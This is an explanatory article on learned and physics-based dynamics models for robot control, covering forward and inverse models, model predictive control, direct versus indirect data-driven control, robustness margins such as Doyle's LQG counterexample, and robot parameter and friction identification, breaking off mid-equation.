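# Learned Dynamics Models for Robot Control

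## What is a plant model, and where does a robot controller use it?

Control engineers use the word *plant* for the physical system that a controller acts on. In robotics, the plant is the robot together with whatever it touches or carries. A *plant model*, or *dynamics model*, is a mathematical function that relates the plant's state and commands to its motion. Engineers traditionally derive this function from the laws of mechanics, but they can also estimate it from recordings of the robot moving, often with a neural network. A model estimated from recordings is called a *learned dynamics model*. Both kinds of model are approximations, and a controller that relies on a poor one can lose accuracy or become unstable.

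### A single-joint arm

Take a rigid arm that swings in a vertical plane about one motorised joint. Let q be its angle from hanging straight down, q' its angular velocity and q'' its angular acceleration. Then

I q'' + b q' + m g l sin(q) = τ

where I is the arm's moment of inertia, b a friction coefficient, m the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the distance from the joint to the centre of mass, and τ the motor's torque. Lee (2026), in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, derives the frictionless version from the kinetic and potential energy of a point mass on a weightless rod. For concreteness, put 1 kg at the end of a 0.5 m rod. The inertia I is then 0.25 kg·m², and the gravity term peaks at about 4.9 N·m, when the arm is horizontal. Let b be 0.1 N·m·s.

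The *state* of the arm is the pair (q, q'). The angle alone is not enough, since an arm at rest at the bottom and an arm swinging through the bottom have different futures. The *command* is the torque τ. *Feedback* means that the controller measures the state and uses the measurement to choose the next command. A simple feedback rule acts like a spring and a damper attached to the target angle q_d:

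τ = K (q_d − q) − D q'

The plant and the controller operating together, with measurements flowing back, form the *closed loop*.

This rule contains no model of the arm, and at rest it produces torque only in proportion to the error. Holding the arm horizontal takes 4.9 N·m, so with K at 50 N·m per radian, the arm sags by about 5.6 degrees before the spring term balances gravity. Adding a term that grows with the accumulated error, which turns the rule into the widely used PID controller, removes the sag only after the error has persisted for a while. With a model, the controller can remove the sag immediately by computing m g l sin(q_d) and adding that torque in advance. If the arm then picks up a 200 g object that the model omits, it sags by about 1.1 degrees.

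### From one joint to a whole robot

For a robot with many joints, q becomes a list of joint angles and τ a list of joint torques. The standard rigid-body equation is

M(q) q'' + C(q, q') q' + g(q) = τ

The mass matrix M(q) gives the torque needed to accelerate the joints. It depends on q because a stretched-out arm is harder to swing than a folded one. Its off-diagonal entries describe coupling between joints, such as the torque required at the shoulder to accelerate the elbow. The term C(q, q') q' collects the Coriolis and centrifugal effects, which appear only when the robot is moving. The vector g(q) holds the torques needed to support the robot's weight, and is different from the constant g.

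In the single-joint arm, M is I, the C term is zero because the inertia is the same at every angle, and g(q) is m g l sin(q). The friction term b q' has to be added because the basic rigid-body equation has no friction. Lee shows that the velocity terms in that equation redistribute kinetic energy without changing the total. Contact also requires extra terms. A walking humanoid has no motor that pushes its torso through space, so its model must include the forces from the ground, and the controller must find joint torques and ground forces that are consistent with each other.

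### Forward and inverse models

The same equation can be used to solve two different problems. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters classify models in their 2011 survey, *Model Learning for Robot Control*, by which quantities are known and which the model must calculate.

A *forward model* takes the current state and command and predicts the next state. For the arm, this means solving for the acceleration,

q'' = (τ − b q' − m g l sin(q)) / I

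and then advancing the velocity and the angle by a small time step. Suppose the arm starts horizontal and at rest, with the motor off. Its acceleration is −19.6 rad/s². After 0.01 s the predicted velocity is −0.196 rad/s, and the arm has dropped by roughly a tenth of a degree. That is a one-step prediction. To predict a full second, the computer repeats the calculation a hundred times, each time using the state it has just predicted as the next starting point. This is a *rollout*. One-step predictions start afresh from a measured state, whereas a rollout carries every early error forward into the rest of the trajectory. A model can therefore look accurate on the first test and poor on the second.

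An *inverse model* takes the current state and a desired motion and returns the command that produces that motion. For the arm, you only need to put numbers into the left-hand side of the original equation. Accelerating upwards at 10 rad/s² from rest at the horizontal takes 2.5 N·m of torque for the inertia and 4.9 N·m for gravity, or 7.4 N·m in all.

Forward models are usually easier to learn than inverse models because they predict effects from causes. An inverse model can have several right answers or none. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters give the example of a robot with more joints than its task needs, which can place its hand at one point in many postures. A standard regression method averages the postures in its data, and the average may not reach the point. This problem does not arise when an inverse model predicts the torques of a rigid arm. Averaging can also make a forward model's prediction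 wrong. If the arm is balanced upright, the slightest disturbance tips it left or right, but a model that predicts the average outcome will have it stay upright.

### Where the model enters control

**Computing the torque for a desired motion.** Here the controller uses an inverse model and adds feedback to correct what is left over. Write e for the tracking error q_d − q. One version of the rule for the arm is

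τ = I (q_d'' + c e' + k e) + b q' + m g l sin(q)

Substituting this into the equation of motion cancels friction and gravity and leaves e'' + c e' + k e = 0. For positive c and k, the error decays like the motion of a damped spring. The cancellation is exact only if the values of I, b and m g l are exact.

A learned inverse model can fill the same role where the physics is hard to model. *Dynamic Properties and Motion Reproducibility of a Compact Pneumatically Actuated Humanoid Upper Body for Data-Driven Control* (2026) describes a robot driven by compressed air, which responds late and sticks and slips. A small neural network, trained on data that accounted for the delay, reduced the tracking error of one shoulder joint to 1.17 in normalised position units, from 8.79 with a PID controller. Tracking improved on all four joints tested. The PID baseline used no model, so the result shows the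 value of having one, but not whether a good physics-based model would have done as well.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a forward model to predict the results of commands. At every control step, it searches for a short sequence of commands whose predicted outcome minimizes an objective function and respects limits such as the maximum torque. It sends only the first command to the robot, measures the new state, and repeats the search.

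MPC is useful when the arm has a weak motor. Suppose the motor can supply only 2 N·m and the task is to bring the arm upright. A steady push from rest lifts the arm to about 50 degrees at most, and then it falls back. The torque rule above would call for more torque than the motor can supply. MPC can find a solution, swinging the arm back and forth to build up energy, because its rollouts include the later benefit of first moving the wrong way. The rollouts must be long enough to include that benefit, and the search must finish before the next command is due. Lee describes a walking controller for the MIT Humanoid that revises a plan of 32 time steps about 90 times per second.

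**A plant model can serve as a simulator for training a policy.** A *policy* is a function that maps measurements to commands, and in current robotics it is often a neural network. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm finds a policy by trying commands, scoring the results with a numerical reward, and adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. This takes many trials, and the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes training in simulation before moving to hardware as a common approach in robotics.

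The simulator is a forward model run repeatedly, much like the arm calculation above. Researchers call a reinforcement learning method "model-free" when the algorithm builds no model of its own, but a policy trained in a simulator still depends on a plant model. The trained policy is fast because it produces a command with one pass through a network and no search. But training has already fitted the policy to the simulator, including the parts of the simulator that are wrong.

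### Learning a model or learning a controller

Data-driven control can be *indirect* or *direct*. In indirect control, the engineer first learns a model from data and then uses it to design a controller. In direct control, the engineer uses the data to design the controller without an explicit model. For the arm, an indirect method would be to record torques and motions, estimate I, b and m g l from them, and use those estimates in the torque rule above. A direct method could be to adjust K and D on the real arm until it tracks well. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) lists PID tuning among the early direct methods, and *The Role of Identification in Data-driven Policy Iteration* (2024) also classifies model-free reinforcement learning as direct.

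A more surprising direct method is data-enabled predictive control, or DeePC, which *Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2018) introduced. It works like MPC but puts a table of recorded data where the model would be. Each column of the table is a short window of past commands and measurements. For a linear system whose behaviour does not change over time, a result known as Willems' fundamental lemma guarantees that every possible trajectory of that length is a weighted sum of the columns, provided the recorded commands were varied enough. The controller can therefore optimise over the weights. The theory asks for at least

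N ≥ (n_u + 1)(L + T_ini + n_x) − 1

recorded samples, where n_u is the number of commands, L the prediction length, T_ini the number of recent samples that pin down the current state, and n_x the number of state variables.

Schoellig and colleagues test this on a simulated car with one command and two state variables, the same dimensions as the arm. With L at 20 and T_ini at 4, the formula gives 51 samples. On flat ground, where the car is linear, DeePC fails with far fewer samples. With 51 it matches MPC with an exact model, and more data doesn't improve it further. On bumpy ground with noisy measurements, the guarantee no longer applies, and DeePC needs more data and careful tuning to approach the performance of MPC with a flat-ground model. Schoellig and colleagues use the standard algorithm in this tutorial and note that other variants target nonlinear systems.

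The main argument for the direct route is that the two-step procedure picks the model that best matches the data, without regard to the control task, and then designs the controller taking that model as given. Dörfler, Coulson and Markovsky (2021) point out in *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* that, except in special cases, nothing guarantees that the best fit followed by the best design gives the best controller. An advantage of the two-step procedure is that a model is compact and engineers have well-developed tools for analysing it. DeePC also tends to need more computation than MPC because its optimisation variables come from the recorded data, according to Vahidi-Moghaddam, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) in *From Shadow to Light*.

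Dörfler and colleagues propose a rule of thumb and support it with simulations: the indirect route does better when the trouble is random noise, and the direct route does better when the chosen type of model cannot represent the plant. Fitting a model averages the noise out, but it also forces the data into the model's shape. Recent comparisons fit this picture loosely:

- In *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (2026), a numerical study of systems that switch between linear behaviours, both routes could guarantee stability when noise was low, and the indirect one needed less data.
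- In *Direct and Indirect Data-Driven Control with Prior Information about the Equilibrium Manifold* (2026), a standard identified model got the plant's resting points wrong. Building in prior knowledge of those points brought the indirect controller level with the direct one, with a faster response and more aggressive commands.
- In *Direct Data Driven Natural Gradient Descent for Control* (2026), a model-based controller and one direct method behaved consistently on a real wheeled robot and in simulation, while a second direct method was hard to tune and less consistent on the hardware.

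The boundary between the direct and indirect approaches is also less sharp than their names suggest. *On Direct vs Indirect Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2021) argues that even the direct approach relies on an implicit model, since the data table represents the plant's behaviour. But the direct approach has no separate model that an engineer can inspect, test and reuse for another task.

### From fitted parameters to neural networks

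The earliest methods for learning a robot's dynamics kept the physics equation and estimated only its constants. For the arm, the torque equals I times q'', plus b times q', plus m g l times sin(q). This equation is nonlinear in the angle q but linear in the unknown constants I, b and m g l, so linear regression on recorded motion can recover all three. The same holds for the full rigid-body equation.

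The recorded motion must be varied enough to determine the parameters, a requirement control theorists call *persistent excitation*. For example, if someone lets the arm swing with the motor off, τ is zero throughout, and multiplying I, b and m g l by any common factor leaves the equation true. The data then determine only the ratios, however long the recording runs. Nguyen-Tuong and Peters also note that the regression often returns physically impossible values, partly because it adjusts the parameters to fit effects that the equation leaves out.

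Adaptive controllers estimated the model while the plant was running. The self-tuning regulator, an early example, re-estimated a forward model and recomputed the control law to match. These methods kept the form of the equation fixed, largely because this allowed a rigorous analysis of stability. The model therefore could not represent any nonlinearity its designers had left out.

In the work that Nguyen-Tuong and Peters survey, the data shape the form of the model as well as its constants. In one of their examples, Schaal and colleagues learned inverse models for a humanoid with 30 joints. The model for a single shoulder motor took 90 inputs (the position, velocity and acceleration of every joint) and combined more than 2,000 small local models. It was more than three times as accurate as a rigid-body model with fitted parameters.

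Neural networks have since become a common choice. Lee cites DeepMPC, a 2015 system that used a learned network inside MPC to cut food, a task whose contact forces are hard to describe with equations. Schoellig and colleagues describe the current range: networks that add a learned correction to a physics-based model, groups of networks that also estimate how uncertain their predictions are, and "world models" such as Dreamer, which compress camera images into an internal state and predict how that state will change.

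## Why can a small model error degrade or destabilise a controller?

The size of a model error does not reliably predict whether it will only reduce accuracy or make the closed loop unstable, so that tracking errors grow instead of shrinking. A 25% error in a mass may add only a few degrees of error, while a motor just over 1% stronger than its model can destabilise a controller that is optimal in theory.

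### From model error to tracking error

Take the torque rule for the single-joint arm again, this time with wrong constants. Write Î and b̂ for the controller's values of the inertia and friction, G for the true value of m g l, and Ĝ for the modelled value. The controller then applies

τ = Î (q_d'' + c e' + k e) + b̂ q' + Ĝ sin(q)

The real arm obeys I q'' + b q' + G sin(q) = τ. Setting the two expressions for τ equal and collecting terms gives

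e'' + c e' + k e = [(I − Î) q'' + (b − b̂) q' + (G − Ĝ) sin(q)] / Î

The right-hand side is zero when the model is exact. Otherwise, it acts like an outside force that keeps pushing the arm off its target.

Suppose the arm carries 2 kg at the end of its 0.5 m rod, but the controller assumes 1.5 kg. It tries to hold the arm horizontal with k at 100 per second squared. At rest, the velocity and acceleration terms vanish and only gravity remains. The true gravity torque is 9.81 N·m and the modelled one 7.36 N·m, so 2.45 N·m is missing. Î is 0.375 kg·m², and the remaining error is

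e = 2.45 / (0.375 × 100) ≈ 0.065 rad

or about 3.7 degrees. Raising k to 400 cuts it to about 0.016 rad, slightly less than one degree. A PID controller's integral term would remove this constant error but lag behind one that changes as the arm moves.

The inertia error matters too when the arm accelerates. At 10 rad/s², the arm needs 1.25 N·m more torque than the model predicts. The wrong mass also weakens the feedback, because the controller multiplies its corrections by Î, which is 75% of the true inertia. The arm therefore responds as if c and k were a quarter lower than intended.

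For a robot with many joints, the same steps give

e'' + K_d e' + K_p e = M̂⁻¹ [(M − M̂) q'' + n − n̂]

where n collects the velocity, gravity and friction torques, and K_d and K_p are matrices of gains. A wrong off-diagonal entry in M̂ turns an acceleration of the elbow into a position error at the shoulder. Leaving the coupling out altogether is usually worse. *Real-Time Implementation and Evaluation of Computed Torque Scheme* describes a comparison on a direct-drive arm at Carnegie Mellon University, with a new command every 2 ms. One controller used the complete dynamics model, and the other treated each joint as a separate linear system. The complete model gave better tracking.

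### Why the gain cannot rise without limit

The upper limit on k comes from effects that the error equation omits, such as the delay between measuring the arm and applying the torque, or the springiness of the gears. Without these effects, an engineer could set k arbitrarily high and ignore the mass.

A delay in the torque can destabilise the controller even when the mass is exactly right, because the torque corrects an error that the arm had a moment ago. Suppose there is no gravity or friction, and c is 2√k, which makes the error die away as fast as possible without oscillating when there is no delay. With k at 100, the closed loop becomes unstable once the delay exceeds about 65 ms. The limit is about 32 ms with k at 400, and 6.5 ms with k at 10,000. Each fourfold increase in k halves the delay that the loop can tolerate.

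Control engineers treat delay, flexibility and wrong masses in a common framework by looking at sine waves. When a linear plant receives a sine wave of frequency ω, it settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled and shifted in time. A complex number P(jω) records both the scaling and the shift. Let P be the model, C the controller, and

P (1 + Δ)

the true plant. Δ is the relative error of the model at each frequency. Now define

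T = P C / (1 + P C)

which engineers call the *complementary sensitivity*. In a loop driven only by the tracking error, T is the ratio of the robot's motion to the commanded motion, as calculated on the model. It is close to 1 for slow motions, which the robot follows, and falls towards zero for motions too fast for it.

Suppose that the controller stabilises the model and that Δ is itself stable. The true closed loop is then also stable if

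|T(jω)| |Δ(jω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

The *small-gain condition* is that |T| |Δ| stays below 1 at every frequency. The model error Δ adds an extra signal to the loop. This signal passes through the plant and the controller, comes back multiplied by −T, and is then multiplied by Δ. If every trip around the loop shrinks the signal, it dies out. If |T| |Δ| reaches 1 at some frequency, some model error of that size will keep the signal going. A particular error of that size may still be harmless, because its timing also matters.

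For the arm with c = 2√k, |T| never exceeds about 1.15. At every frequency, the real 2 kg arm moves only 75% as far as the 1.5 kg model predicts, so |Δ| is 0.25 and the product |T||Δ| is at most 0.29. The wrong mass that caused the 3.7-degree error therefore does not come close to destabilising the arm.

A delay of h seconds is different because its |Δ| depends on frequency:

|Δ(jω)| = 2 |sin(ωh/2)|

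The relative model error from a delay h is tiny for slow motions, reaches 1 when ω is about 1.05/h, and peaks at 2. For a 10 ms delay, the error reaches 100% at about 17 Hz. The controller must bring |T| below 1 before that frequency, so it can't follow motions that fast. Delay therefore limits the speed of response, however strong the motor. On the arm with k at 100, the small-gain condition guarantees stability for delays up to about 63 ms, close to the actual limit of 65 ms.

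Flexibility can limit the controller more severely. If a springy gear joins the motor to the arm, the arm resonates at some frequency. With light damping, say 2% of critical, it swings about 25 times as far at that frequency as a rigid model predicts, so |Δ| is about 25 and |T| must be below 0.04. If the position sensor is on the arm's side of the spring and the controller does not filter out the resonance, a k of 100 is stable only if the resonance is above about 80 Hz, and a k of 400 only if it is above about 160 Hz. Yet a resonance at 80 Hz hardly changes the arm's response to slow commands, so the model would look nearly perfect to an engineer who recorded only slow motions.

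Many industrial robots have flexible, geared joints. Minis and Uebel (1992) found in *Robust Tuning of Robot Control Systems* that the standard computed-torque method cannot be applied directly to these robots because their joints add extra dynamics.

Models usually become less accurate as frequency rises, so the practical rule is to keep T near 1 where the model is good and reduce it before |Δ| reaches 1. A model that stays accurate at higher frequencies therefore allows a faster robot as well as a more precise one.

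### Optimal controllers and their margins

So far the gains c and k have been the engineer's choice. Optimal control calculates them from a cost. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) applies to a linear plant x' = A x + B u, where x is the state and u the command. It minimises the integral of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where the matrix Q sets the penalty for being away from the target and R the penalty for effort. The solution is a fixed rule, u = −K x, and it requires a measurement of every state variable.

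Continuous-time LQR with a single command has guaranteed stability margins, whatever the plant and the weights. The closed loop stays stable for any true input gain above half the modelled value. It also tolerates up to 60 degrees of extra phase lag.

The guarantee does not hold in discrete time, in which digital controllers work. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which raising the input gain by a fraction 2√σ is enough to destabilise the loop, where σ is the penalty on control effort. This fraction is 20% at σ = 0.01 and shrinks towards zero with σ.

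Robots also rarely measure every state variable, and their sensors are noisy. The *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) controller therefore adds a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the real plant. At each moment the filter compares the measured output with the copy's output and corrects the copy's state in proportion to the difference. The controller then applies the LQR rule to this estimated state. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower average cost.

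In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, asked what margins LQG guarantees and showed by a counterexample that there are none. His plant has two state variables, one command and one measurement:

x₁' = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂' = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ and v is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is the average of q (x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q is now a weight and not the joint angle. The optimal command is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between measured and predicted output, with

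f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now let the true plant respond to m u instead of u, while the filter's copy still assumes m = 1. For the loop to be stable, both of these conditions must hold:

d + f − 4 + 2 (m − 1) d f > 0

1 + (1 − m) d f > 0

If q = σ = 60, then d = f = 10. The first condition becomes 16 + 200 (m − 1) > 0, or m > 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100 (1 − m) > 0, or m < 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An actuator just over 1% stronger than its model, or a little over 7% weaker, destabilises the optimal controller.

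If the controller could measure both states, the same f would give a stable loop for every m above 0.2. The fragility therefore comes from combining the feedback with the filter. When the actuator is stronger than modelled, the real plant moves further than the copy. The filter treats the difference as random disturbance and corrects for it with gain d, and the feedback acts on the corrected estimate with gain f. This is why d f multiplies the error m − 1 in both conditions. Choosing weights for faster control, or a filter that relies more on its sensor, raises d f and narrows the margin. Doyle added that margins can be just as small for stable plants as for unstable ones like this.

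Sigurd Skogestad, a specialist in process control, asked Doyle how often this happens in practice. He observed that LQG, repackaged inside MPC, is used almost everywhere, yet few people mention its poor margins. He wondered whether the problem had disappeared because engineers choose reasonable weights.

Skogestad's own calculations gave mixed results. With Doyle's disturbance, which affects both states equally, no choice of q and σ gives an acceptable margin. At best, the gain can rise by only 6% or fall by 12.5% before the loop becomes unstable. Skogestad thought this disturbance was the most unusual feature of the example, so he let it enter only at the command input. With q and σ both at 1, the margin was only 8% upwards and 9% downwards. But when he designed the filter with σ = 10¹², the loop tolerated gains from 0.47 to 167 times the modelled value, almost as good as LQR. A PID controller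 with simple standard tuning was stable for any gain above a third of the modelled value, but it tolerated less than a third as much delay as the LQG design with σ = 10¹².

This plant is not inherently difficult to control, and robust controllers for it exist. But the LQG designer obtained one by falsely telling the filter that the noise was much larger than the real disturbance, so the controller is no longer optimal for the real disturbance. Skogestad's examples give good reason to doubt that sensible-looking weights are enough without a check of the margins, though they don't show how common the problem is among working controllers. The same caution applies to MPC when a filter supplies its state, although robust versions of MPC plan for a range of possible plants.

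### Designing from an estimated model

Doyle takes the model error as given. When the model is learned from data, the error shrinks as the data grow, so one can ask how quickly the controller improves.

The simplest form of indirect control is *certainty equivalence*, which treats the estimated model as exactly true. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, analysed it for both LQR and LQG. Let ε be an upper bound on the error in the model's matrices, J* the lowest possible cost, and Ĵ the cost of the certainty-equivalent controller on the real plant. They proved that for small enough ε,

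Ĵ − J* ≤ C ε²

where C depends on the plant and the cost. The square arises because the optimal controller sits at the bottom of a valley. A small step away from the bottom changes the height only slightly, and a step twice as large costs four times as much.

A model error can raise the control cost only slightly. In a one-variable example, the plant is x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t plus noise, and the cost penalises x² and u² equally. If the estimated model overstates the effect of the command by 10%, the certainty-equivalent controller's cost is 0.14% above the optimum. With a 20% overstatement, it is 0.54% above.

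The estimation error typically falls as 1/√N with N samples, so the extra control cost falls as 1/N.

The theorem applies only when the model error is small enough, and that range can be narrow. Outside it, the theorem does not guarantee even stability. One version of C for LQR contains the fifteenth power of a number that bounds the sizes of the plant's matrices and the optimal gain. C also grows as the optimal closed loop gets closer to instability. These are worst-case constants from a proof, and Mania and colleagues say that they could be tightened, but there is still little room for model error when even the best controller only just stabilises the plant.

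A *robust* method uses a bound on the estimate's error to find a controller that stabilises every plant within that bound. Dean and colleagues had earlier proposed such a method for LQR. Its guaranteed extra cost grows in proportion to ε instead of ε², so it falls only as 1/√N, but the guarantee holds for considerably larger errors. In experiments by Dean and colleagues, certainty equivalence likewise needed a more accurate model than the robust method, but performed better once it had one. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness is important when the uncertainty is moderate.

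*Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems* (Zheng, Furieri and colleagues, 2020) extended the robust approach to plants with hidden states. The procedure estimates the plant's frequency response from a recorded trajectory and bounds the estimate's error by ε at every frequency. It searches only among controllers for which the command's response to sensor noise, calculated on the model, is at most 1/ε at every frequency. This is the small-gain condition again, for an error that adds to the plant instead of multiplying it. Every controller that meets the condition stabilises the true plant if the error bound is correct.

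The performance loss is again linear in ε. The method also requires a plant that is stable without a controller. If the plant is unstable, the difference between its response and the model's may be unbounded, leaving no finite ε to design with. The method therefore cannot be used for a robot balancing upright, where a stability guarantee would be especially useful.

An engineer therefore has a reason to trade some performance for robustness when data is scarce, and to stop doing so once it is plentiful. It is hard to know how much data is enough for a given robot, since the constants that set this threshold depend on the true plant.

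### Which errors matter, and how much data they take

A single bound ε on the model error does not distinguish between parameters, although errors in different parameters affect the controller differently. To hold the arm still, the controller needs an accurate value of m g l, but an error in the friction coefficient b has no effect because the arm is not moving. An experiment may also identify only some of the parameters. For example, holding the arm at several angles gives m g l but no information about viscous friction.

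Lee and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on what any learning method can achieve for LQG. The learner receives N recorded trajectories from the plant and must return a fixed linear controller. For a plant with one unknown parameter, the limit on the expected extra cost is

extra cost ≥ H / (4 F N)

H is the curvature of the cost, which measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer uses a wrong parameter value. F is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely one recorded trajectory determines the parameter. With several parameters, H and F become matrices and the ratio H/F becomes the trace of H F⁻¹, so an error raises the cost a lot when it lies in a direction that strongly affects control and that can barely be estimated from the data.

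For large enough N, the limit applies to the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the one under study. The neighbourhood is needed because an algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same controller could look perfect on the one plant that controller happened to suit.

Under those conditions, the limit applies to every algorithm, including direct methods and reinforcement learning methods that feed a policy a history of measurements. Certainty equivalence with a maximum-likelihood estimate has an extra cost that approaches H / (2 F N) as the data grow. This is within a factor of two of the limit, and Lee and colleagues regard the method as asymptotically optimal. With abundant data and the right form of model, a cleverer algorithm can improve the result only a little, but better experiments can still help because they increase F.

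Their first example is a discrete-time relative of Doyle's plant with an unknown input gain. One parameter, σ, sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on effort. As σ shrinks, H grows as 2048 σ^(−3/2), while F and the optimal cost approach constants. Making σ a hundred times smaller therefore requires a thousand times as much data to keep the extra cost at a given level.

Surprisingly, a better sensor makes the controller harder to learn. Low sensor noise and a small penalty on control effort lead the optimal design to use aggressive gains that leave the closed loop almost unstable. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived. A variant that is stable without control has the same growth rate but a constant about 800 times smaller, so the growth rate alone does not determine how much data a plant needs.

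The second example, a *non-minimum-phase* plant, is less artificial. Such a plant first moves the wrong way after a command, as the tip of a flexible arm can when the motor turns its base. A number ξ sets how close part of the plant's state is to being impossible to infer from the sensor readings. When ξ is small, the control cost is high even with a perfect model. As ξ shrinks, the recorded data become more informative, but the sensitivity H grows much faster. Halving an already small ξ raises the lower limit on the extra cost about sixteenfold and roughly doubles the ratio of that limit to the optimal cost.

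In a third case, the two difficulties compound. The plant's sensor measures a weighted combination of the two states, and increasing one weight, s, makes the cost more sensitive to the unknown parameter and the data less informative. The amount of data required grows as s³, even though the optimal cost stays near 28. Adding random probing commands during data collection raised F by a factor of more than 900 at the largest amount tested, but did not change the growth rate of the data requirement. Lee and colleagues conclude that engineers should choose sensors and mechanics with learning in mind, instead of relying on the algorithm to compensate for a poor design.

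Data from a controller that already works well can also lack persistent excitation. If the command is always the same function of the state, it may be impossible to separate the command's effect from the plant's own motion in the recordings. F can then be zero for a parameter that the optimal controller depends on. Adding small random variations to the command restores the missing information.

All of these results assume that some choice of parameters makes the model exactly right. Lee and colleagues also examine a case where none does, using a variant of their Doyle-type plant in which the command acts on both states. The learner estimates the command's effect on the first state correctly but assumes a fixed, slightly wrong value for its effect on the second. The extra cost is then proportional to the square of that fixed error times H. More data does not reduce it, and because H grows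 without limit as σ shrinks, even a tiny error of this kind can make the extra cost arbitrarily large. Control engineers call this a *structural error*, meaning one that no choice of parameters can remove. The rigid-body equation has several, including those caused by the friction and flexibility of real joints.

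## What do physics-based robot models leave out?

A physics-based model can fail to match a real robot's behavior in four ways, and better calibration fully fixes only one of them. The single-joint arm can illustrate all four.

If the equation has the right form but the wrong value of m g l, it has a parameter error, which an engineer can remove by recording suitable motions and refitting. If the joint's friction is nearly the same at every speed but the model's only friction term is b q', which grows with speed, the model has a structural error. The engineer then has to add a term instead of collecting more data. A quadrotor model that omits air drag also has a structural error.

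The model may also lack an input. Suppose the arm twice passes through the same angle at the same velocity and torque, but accelerates differently because its gearbox is cold on one pass and warm on the other. No function of angle, velocity and torque can predict both accelerations. The gearbox temperature is an *unmeasured internal state*, and engineers can either add a sensor to measure it or estimate it from the robot's recent history.

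Finally, the equations may be accurate but take too long to solve between one command and the next. Calibration doesn't help here. A faster computer might, but engineers often simplify the equations instead, which brings back structural error.

### Estimating a rigid robot's parameters

Each rigid link has ten inertial parameters: its mass, the three coordinates of its centre of mass multiplied by that mass, and six numbers for its rotational inertia. As with the single-joint arm, the torques are linear in these numbers, so the rigid-body equation becomes

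τ = Y(q, q', q'') φ

where φ lists the parameters of all the links and Y is a matrix that the engineer calculates from the motion. Viscous friction coefficients can join the list. Stacking the equations from every recorded sample gives a tall matrix W and a long vector of measured torques t. The least-squares estimate is

φ̂ = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ t

This problem is convex, as *Coordinate-Independent Robot Model Identification* (2026) points out, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Solving it also does not require simulating the robot repeatedly.

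The inverse exists only if every parameter can be determined separately from the motion, which is never possible for a robot bolted to the floor. In the single-joint arm, the gravity torque depends on the mass only through the product m l. A heavy arm with its centre of mass near the joint can therefore produce the same torques as a lighter one with its centre of mass further out. Engineers estimate only the combinations that affect the torques, called *base parameters*. They can find these combinations by applying a standard matrix decomposition to W, one of the methods that *A Geometric Method for Base Parameter Analysis in Robot Inertia Identification* (2025) reviews.

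The choice of motion matters because the variance of the estimate is roughly proportional to (WᵀW)⁻¹. *Scalable Real2Sim* (2025) uses this formula to choose informative motions, first for the robot arm and then for an object in its gripper. A common choice of motion is a sum of sine waves at each joint.

According to *Data-driven Interpretable Hybrid Robot Dynamics* (2025), Atkeson used least squares on the PUMA arm in 1986 and predicted torques much better than a model built from design drawings did. Legged robots need an extra step because the ground forces are usually unknown. *Physically-Consistent Parameter Identification of Robots in Contact* (2024) removes those forces by keeping only the part of the equations that they do not affect.

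A model that fits its data well can still be dangerous. In *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm*, Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026) fitted models of a seven-joint arm to recordings of 40 different motions, each sampled at four rates. Of the 160 least-squares fits, 93 gave a mass matrix that was not *positive definite* at some pose in the recording used for the fit. When they checked a much wider range of poses, 130 fits gave such a matrix.

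Positive definiteness means that a push in any direction produces some acceleration in that direction. A model whose mass matrix lacks this property predicts that certain pushes will accelerate the arm backwards. The torque rule from the previous section multiplies its corrections by the modelled mass matrix, so in those directions it would push the arm away from the target. Oaki and colleagues calculated that, for one of their least-squares models, the resulting error would grow with a time constant of 3 ms.

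A model with physically impossible parameters can predict torque about as well as a valid one. One such model had an error of 0.169 N·m on motions left out of the fit, compared with 0.168 N·m for the model finally accepted, whose mass matrix was positive definite at all 221,875 poses checked. The physically possible parameter values form a convex set, so an engineer can restrict the fit to them without making it much harder to solve.

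Oaki and colleagues also found that a physically real parameter may not be worth estimating. Their full model had 65 parameters, 18 of which described small asymmetries in the links. Adding those 18 to a 39-parameter model worsened predictions on new motions in all seven comparisons, by 0.5% to 5.9%. Together, the 18 parameters contributed only 1.7% of the torque, while the full model left 27% unexplained. Much of that remainder appeared to be ripple from the coarse angle sensors rather than missing physics.

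### Friction, gears and actuators

Friction in a geared joint usually falls and then rises as the joint speeds up. A standard description, the *Stribeck curve*, is

τ_f = [τ_C + (τ_S − τ_C) exp(−|q'| / v_S)] sgn(q') + b q'

The motor must overcome the torque τ_S to start the joint moving. As the joint speeds up past v_S, this torque falls towards the constant sliding friction τ_C, known as *Coulomb friction*, while the viscous term b q' grows. Because v_S is inside the exponential, the friction torque is no longer linear in the unknown parameters. *Probabilistic Latent Variable Modeling for Dynamic Friction Identification and Estimation* (2024) notes that this considerably complicates the fit, which now needs an iterative search and a reasonable starting guess.

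Even a well-fitted curve goes out of date as the gearbox warms up. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, cite a change of 40% to 60% in the friction parameters for a temperature difference of 50 K. Standard industrial robots have no sensor for the gearbox temperature. Bauer and colleagues therefore estimate it by tracking heat. Friction heats the lubricant at a rate equal to the friction torque times the motor speed, and the heat flows through the housing to the air:

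C_L T_L' = |τ_f θ'| − K_LH (T_L − T_H)

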